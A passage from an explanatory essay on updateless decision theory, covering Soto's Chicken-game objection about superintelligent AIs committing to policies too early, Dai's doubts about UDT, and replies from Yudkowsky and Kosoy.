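The running total swings further in each direction with every term, so we can't use UDT to compare this policy with doing nothing. With average values, the series is −1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 + …, which adds up to −1/3, so the policy is bad. But using averages to avoid the problem means accepting the developer's trick with the solar storm.

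### Priors that commit too early

UDT faces a different difficulty when others can respond to your policy, as they could if an explosion produced several superintelligent machines with conflicting goals. Some people expect such machines to avoid conflict by being updateless. Soto (2024) argues against this in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, using the game of Chicken.

Suppose that two AIs each choose whether to be aggressive or to yield. If only one is aggressive, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both yield, each gets 5, and if both are aggressive, each loses 30. An AI that is 90 per cent confident that its rival will yield expects

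0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6

from being aggressive, and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from yielding. It may therefore commit itself to aggression before learning anything more, in the hope that its rival will notice and back down. If the rival has the same prior and does the same, both lose 30. They could avoid this if they knew that they would choose alike, since two yielding AIs get 5 each, but AIs with different designs and histories may not know that.

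Waiting to see what a rival does is also risky, because a rival that knows the agent will yield to aggression has a reason to be aggressive. So the agent has to decide from its prior which future information it will allow to influence its actions. If it fixes its policy too early, it may rely on mistaken beliefs or miss an important possibility. Soto considers it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

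Yudkowsky replied that UDT doesn't require anyone to avoid information. An updateless agent can learn everything and then respond as its past self would have wanted, which stops the information from harming it. Soto agreed that such an agent can keep learning, but argued that agents with different priors will make their actions depend on different information. He saw no convincing argument that their policies will be compatible.

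This objection doesn't affect the two decisions at the start, because nobody in them reacts to the policy. It would matter more for a government deciding whether to announce that it will match a rival's AI programme whatever happens.

### Dai's doubts and the replies

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai himself wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. One of his doubts is about the idea that SSA and SIA express different preferences, which he wrote "seems to sidestep the problem" and leaves open where the preferences are supposed to come from. UDT assumes that an agent can examine its own program and work out mathematically which other agents will decide as it does. People can't do this, so it is unclear how they should judge whether their decisions are linked to anyone else's. UDT also doesn't deal with ordinary selfishness,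 since it evaluates whole worlds from no particular person's point of view.

Another of his puzzles is that following UDT can leave you worse off than your neighbours. Suppose that 90 per cent of a population uses UDT and the rest uses causal decision theory. They meet in random pairs, and nobody can tell who uses which theory. Each person gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The UDT users cooperate, since most of their partners will do the same, and get 1.8 on average. The causal decision theorists defect and get 2.8 on average.

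One reply in the discussion is that this is no stranger than any other case in which people benefit because others wrongly expect them to cooperate. The UDT users would get less if they all defected, so they have no reason to regret their policy. This answers the charge that UDT is irrational, but not Dai's point that a causal reasoner in such a population has no reason to adopt it.

Kosoy was more optimistic. She replied that none of the older mathematical versions of UDT is correct, but that later work has supported the basic idea and many of its recommendations. Part of that work is her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she discusses in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). She says it gives definite but bizarre answers in cases with several copies. One way to apply it to people is to accept that experiences worse than death don't matter, and that only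 the best-off of your copies counts. Kosoy dislikes this option and is looking for others. If it were right, a company could run a billion miserable copies of a mind without doing harm, as long as one copy was happy. Dai was not persuaded, and still considered most of his problems wide open.
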